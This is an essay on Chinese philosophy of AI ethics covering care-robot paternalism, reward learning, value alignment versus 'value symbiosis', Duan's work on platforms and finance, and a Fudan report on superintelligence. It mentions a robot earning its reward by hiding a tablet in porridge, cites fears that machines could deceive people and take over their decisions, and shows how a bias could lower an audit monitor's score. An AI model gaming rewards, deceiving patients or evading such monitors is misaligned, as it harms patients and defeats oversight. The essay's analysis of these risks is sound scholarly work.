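Suppose missing the tablet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a stroke, which would bring suffering of intensity 10 for 1,000 days. The expected harm is 10 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 10 units. Pressing her to take it has a 90% chance of causing distress of intensity 4 for half a day, an expected harm of 1.8 units, so the robot should press her. But if there is also a 10% chance that she stops trusting the robot and loses help worth 2 units a day for 60 days, the expected harm of pressing her rises by 12 units to 13.8, and the robot should leave her alone.

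The decision depends on a guess about trust, which nobody has measured. Wang Liang makes a similar point about Utilibot, a proposed robot that would maximise well-being. Physical health is fairly easy to quantify, but experience and relationships are not.

A robot that learns from examples avoids some of this. Under Wang Liang's plan, it would first imitate good examples, perhaps recordings of skilled nurses in this case. It would then improve through reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and receives rewards for those that serve a goal. It might learn that she accepts the tablet more readily after breakfast, a detail no programmer would have thought to include.

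A robot trained on examples and rewards learns whatever they contain. A recording of a nurse gently persuading a patient may not show that the nurse knew why the patient was afraid. And if the robot is rewarded for each tablet the patient swallows, it can earn the reward by hiding a tablet in the porridge.

Wang Liang discusses an experiment by Gu Tianlong and colleagues that shows how designers might prevent this. They trained a simulated agent to fetch a prescription drug, giving it 10 points for bringing the drug home and minus 10 for failing. They also used rules from a Chinese code of conduct for secondary-school pupils. They penalised the agent for jumping the queue, stealing the drug or attacking the pharmacist, and rewarded it for helping old people or returning extra change. The agent learned to bring the drug home and to obey the rules as far as possible.

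Wang Liang objects that the researchers chose the experiment's moral rewards in advance, which amounts to writing a list of rules in another form. Good conduct also remained secondary to buying the drug, which Wang Liang considers wrong if the agent meets a dying man on the way. Wang Liang admits, however, that learning systems need a great many examples, may forget old lessons as they learn new ones, and may make decisions that are impossible to explain.

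Ho rejects the assumption that a robot may do whatever a person may do, as long as it behaves equally well. The test case is paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Ho concludes that robots should face stricter limits on paternalism than people do, because a robot can't have a personal relationship with anyone. If so, better training wouldn't exempt a robot from those limits, and even a perfect copy of a good nurse would be a bad care robot, because it wouldn't be allowed to say things like "Come on, for me" that a nurse who has known a patient for ten years may say.

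Under stricter limits, some patients will miss doses that a little pressure would have got them to take. A sensible design would probably use both methods. Fixed rules would forbid the robot to force or deceive the patient and require it to call a nurse when a missed dose is dangerous. Within those limits, the robot could learn when and how to ask. A doctor would have to agree with the patient beforehand on which refusals count as dangerous, because neither method can determine this.

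### Value alignment or value symbiosis?

Xia thinks both methods belong to a mistaken project, value alignment, which tries to make an AI system's values agree with human ones. He objects that people don't share a single set of values, that their values change, and that alignment may entrench the dominant group's values. He also takes a technical objection from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that much of what people know is skill rather than facts. A carer, for example, shows patience in how she moves an arm, and adjusts to small signs from the person she is helping. Xia doubts that written rules, texts or ratings of a model's answers could teach this skill to a machine without a body.

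Machines also have to tell what is relevant. Xia retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a robot must fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the cart that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same cart. The second works out the consequences of its actions, including any effect on the colour of the room, and is still calculating when the bomb explodes. The third is still sorting relevant consequences from irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off. On this view, people judge relevance better because their bodily needs make some things matter to them.

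This objection is now only partly convincing. The models that METR tested have no bodily needs, yet they finished a day's work in software, which they could not have done if they got stuck like Dennett's second robot. Xia's point about touch and movement is stronger, and it is the one that matters in nursing.

His solution is to give AI a vulnerable body and let it develop values of its own. He recognizes that those values might be hostile to people, so he proposes "value symbiosis" (价值共生), based on two principles. Under mutual benefit, humans and machines each do better when the other flourishes. Under mutual recognition, each accepts that the other has value in itself and not merely as a means.

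Xia would secure mutual benefit by keeping people and machines from competing. Machines might prefer to live in deserts, or might do the dangerous work while people write poetry. People might produce the electricity that machines need. No machine should control the production of every resource or have more general abilities than humans. Mutual recognition would require machines to be capable of empathy and to share a world of experience with people.

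Someone must impose these safeguards, which is a problem. A machine that forms its own values might not like deserts, and a superintelligence could presumably learn to run a power station. Xia introduced symbiosis because he thought that people could not simply install values, yet his safeguards are top-down rules about what kinds of machine people may build. He doesn't claim to have settled the matter. He doesn't choose between alignment and symbiosis because he thinks they suit different technologies, and he expects each solution to bring new risks.

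Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, fear that machines could deceive people about values, then take over their decisions, and finally reshape human values to fit their own. Duan has a similar worry about systems that steer people. But Sun and Wang respond by treating humans and AI as two balanced subjects, which seems a strange remedy when people are already giving up too much authority.

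*人工智能价值对齐中的元价值规范探析* (An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment), a 2026 reply to the critics of alignment, accepts part of Xia's case. It holds that bottom-up approaches, including value symbiosis, are useful but can't replace top-down design. It proposes a higher "meta-norm", a rule for judging other rules, under which machines should act only in ways that could become universal in a shared life of humans and machines. On this view, every specific goal remains incomplete and open to revision, but anyone who revises one must justify the change as fully as possible.

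The care robot example shows what this test adds. Hiding a tablet in one patient's porridge might help her. But if every care robot did it, no patient could trust her breakfast, so the practice fails the test even if it gets more tablets swallowed. Asking her after breakfast to take the tablet passes easily, and the robot can keep learning how to ask.

The meta-norm helps less with the woman who may be confused, because the rule "respect refusals unless the patient can't decide" also satisfies it, and that rule still leaves the robot to judge whether she can decide. It is also unclear who decides whether the reasons for a revision are good enough. In a case like hers, the patient or someone she trusts should decide, since a capable machine could probably produce a persuasive reason for almost anything.

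## How was the book received, and where did its author go next?

Web searches for the book's Chinese title with words such as "review" and "reading" found no signed review and no work that cites the book. Ordinary search engines cover Chinese journals poorly, so this doesn't show that Chinese philosophers ignored it. There is better evidence of how other writers use Duan's papers.

### How other writers use his work

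Authors in China have cited at least four papers that Duan published between 2018 and 2020, on algorithmic power, the analytical society, ethical calibration, and sudden changes in digital technology and automation. In his 2024 article on the "granular society", Wang Shijun relies on two of these papers to support his account of constant watching and analysis, two of the five features he attributes to this society.

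Wang Shijun says that Duan's remark about a world that watches people tirelessly goes straight to the point, and he objects to neither paper. He takes only the description of surveillance from the paper on ethical calibration and looks elsewhere for remedies. He wants three "iron cages" to restrain public power, platform companies and technology that escapes control. His suggestions for platforms include antitrust action, digital taxes and turning private platforms into public ones. These measures act directly on institutions, whereas much of the remedy in Duan's 2008 essay depended on users governing themselves.

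Wang Shijun also helps explain why users don't organise and leave a dominant service together, a question Duan left open in 2008. He argues that detailed data expose the small differences between people and make it harder for them to see themselves as a group. A government that knows these differences can also treat people differently, which weakens their resistance. A company could do the same. If a shopping site raised its fees for most sellers but lowered them for the few hundred who are best connected, the sellers most able to lead a boycott would have a reason to stay.

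He also adds to Duan's "market spiral." Drawing on the Canadian scholar Nick Srnicek, he notes that a platform with more users collects more data, which improves its predictions, and that it builds a system of products that rivals can't join. Even users who moved together would therefore lose some of what made the old service useful.

The argument about division is only partly convincing, because Wang Shijun himself says that the granular society combines extreme difference with extreme connection. People can also find each other through the networks that sort them. Organising is probably hardest when people, unlike the medical staff at Stanford, each get a different result and can't see anyone else's.

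### Chinese and Western sources

Hou's survey of Chinese research on AI ethics found frequent references to Western philosophy, and Duan's 2008 essay fits the pattern. Duan even took his ethics of the self from Foucault, although Confucian philosophy has a long tradition of self-cultivation.

The book's frame is more Chinese than this suggests. Several Chinese philosophers were already writing about "information civilization", and Cheng presented the idea in English at a conference on the philosophy of information in Gothenburg in June 2017. A reasonable guess is that the book uses mostly European theory to answer a question Chinese philosophers had framed, but Duan may have changed that balance in the twelve years between the essay and the book.

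The term "analytical society" (解析社会) is hard to attribute to either Duan or Kucklick. The Chinese translation of Kucklick's book on the granular society, published in 2018, describes that society with the same word, 解析, which can mean either analysing something or resolving it into fine detail. Duan's paper on the analytical society appeared a year later. The word is common in Chinese, so the overlap doesn't prove that he borrowed it, but it does show how similar their vocabularies had become.

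A theory's origin doesn't determine whether it is right, but it matters more when the theory has to justify a rule, such as one about cameras in a Chinese city, to people who don't share its assumptions. Duan's next project tried to draw on both traditions to address a problem of this kind.

### Face recognition and conflicts of values

Duan was a fellow at the Berggruen Institute's China Center in 2020–2021. According to the institute's profile, he planned to study the ethics of developing and using face recognition, and to lead the drafting of a comprehensive report. He also planned to examine what China could learn from other societies' attitudes to the technology, and to draw on China's own cultural and philosophical background. The profile does not name any Chinese thinker or school that he would use.

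The project was much narrower than the 2008 essay, which covered the whole of information space. A narrow subject makes precise rules possible. For example, rules for a camera at the gate of a housing estate can specify who keeps the images, for how long, and whether a resident may use a key instead.

Comparing attitudes is a weaker basis for such rules. If most people in a country accept face scans, they may have good reasons or may just find the scans convenient. The comparison would be most useful for finding objections and safeguards that Chinese debate had missed.

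By then Duan was also a deputy chairman of China's Committee of Big Data Experts and sat on the editorial boards of two international journals, one on information and ethics and the other on responsible innovation. According to the profile, he also worked closely with industry. This gave him a chance to influence designs before companies settled them, as responsible innovation requires, but it also brought him close to the kind of businesses he had criticised in 2008.

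In November 2022 Duan spoke at the World Internet Conference, and China Daily included his remarks in *Quotable quotes from tech moguls at 2022 World Internet Conference* (2022). He said that data and algorithms were causing "unprecedented value conflicts and ethical choices", and called for dialogue across disciplines and cultures about the "value basis and ethical basis" of digital technology and AI.

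Duan's conference remarks keep the book's concern with foundations, but they describe the difficulty differently from his 2008 essay. The essay traced harm to unequal power between the people who build information space and the people who use it. In the remarks, the difficulty is that values conflict, and he hopes dialogue will help. Dialogue suits a hospital weighing patients' privacy against medical research, where both sides may be acting in good faith. It is less likely to settle a dispute between a games company and the parents of a teenager who can't stop playing, because the company profits from the problem.

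A few sentences at a public event are poor evidence that Duan had given up his earlier view. In an article published the same year, he still called for limits on the abuse of surveillance.

### Financial large models

In 2024 Duan turned to a single industry, finance, with *走向负责任和可问责的金融大模型伦理治理* (Towards Ethical Governance of a Responsible and Accountable Financial Big Model). The paper opened the March issue of the journal 智能社会研究, which also carried a Chinese translation of Aula and Bowles's *Stepping Back from Data and AI for Good* (2024). That paper is about the kind of language Duan had used in 2022, when he said he wanted technology to become a "force for good".

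A large model is trained on a great deal of data and can do many different tasks. In finance, it might answer customers' questions, summarise company reports or help to assess loans. The title includes both responsibility and accountability, which are easy to confuse. A responsible bank takes care to prevent harm, but it may not be accountable, which means having to explain its decisions to somebody who can impose consequences. In 2008, Duan borrowed a World Bank list that included accountability as a condition for giving ordinary people more power. In 2024, he applied the idea to large models.

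Large models make accountability harder than in the earlier example of a single bank's credit score, because several banks can use the same model and make the same mistakes. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable applicants (the example is not Duan's). If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same reliable applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If they use the same model, data and cut-off, the chance is 1 in 10. Real banks fall somewhere in between, because they often see the same credit records. Each bank's error rate is 10% in either case, so a regulator would have to compare the banks' decisions to detect the change.

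It can also be hard to know whom to blame, as with Tesla's Autopilot. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence, 2026), Yang Qingfeng and colleagues recommend a clear chain of responsibility, records of what the system did, outside audits, and a human who is ultimately responsible in high-risk cases. In finance, they want people to be able to appeal, and they warn that an algorithm may discriminate through a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for a person's background even if the bank never asks about it.

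### The Fudan report on superintelligence

Duan was one of nine expert advisers on a report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, which Fudan University published in July 2026. He was not in the writing group, so although the role shows his standing in the field, it doesn't mean he shares the report's views. The report's notes on its advisers list him at two centres of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one for cultural development and one for AI research.

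The report describes a critical tradition in AI ethics concerned with who controls the data, computing power and models, and who gains and who loses from automation. It links this tradition to Heidegger, among others, and says it has lost influence. Duan's 2008 essay clearly belongs to this tradition.

Yang Qingfeng and colleagues themselves emphasise relationships. They borrow from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes people as living inside shared spaces, the smallest of which is the "bubble" formed by two people who are close. Their main case is a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and died by suicide two months later. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues argue that the man and the chatbot had formed a distorted bubble, because he had emotional needs and the chatbot could bear none of a partner's responsibilities.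 Duan's older questions about who designs for attachment and who profits from it also apply here, and answering them would help identify somebody who could change the design.

The proposed remedy is an "intelligent contract" between people and machines, in which a system stops and asks for help when its rules conflict. This resembles Duan's "ethical reflection arc" but is more specific. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public would decide the case, and the system would then adopt the decision as a new rule.

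In the authors' example, one rule requires a machine to enter a house to save someone, and another forbids it to enter because of the owner's privacy. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that accepted both rules could justify any action. The authors therefore use a logic with four values: true, false, both and neither. The system marks the conflict as "both", suspends its decision and sends the committee an explanation. This keeps the contradiction from spreading, but waiting can still do harm, because the machine stays outside while the committee deliberates, as the privacy rule requires.

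The system also needs a way to notice trouble. The report's sample code compares the working model with an ideal reference model. For each word or part of a word that arrives, it measures how much more the text surprises the working model than the reference model, and adds up the differences:

friction = Σ ln(*p*ᵣ / *p*ₘ)

*p*ᵣ is the probability that the reference model gave to the word, and *p*ₘ is the probability that the working model gave to it. An audit begins when the total passes a threshold, set at 0.5 in the code. If the reference model gave a word a probability of 0.4 and the working model gave it 0.2, the friction is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a single word is enough to trigger an audit. The total isn't adjusted for length, so a working model that does worse by 0.01 per word would trigger an audit after 51 words, however harmless the conversation.

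More seriously, surprise is a poor measure of wrongdoing. If the probabilities are the other way round, 0.2 from the reference model and 0.4 from the working one, the friction is minus 0.69. Suppose a bank's working model assigns refusals for applicants from a poor district a higher probability than the reference model does. Each such refusal it processes then lowers the total friction and makes an audit less likely.
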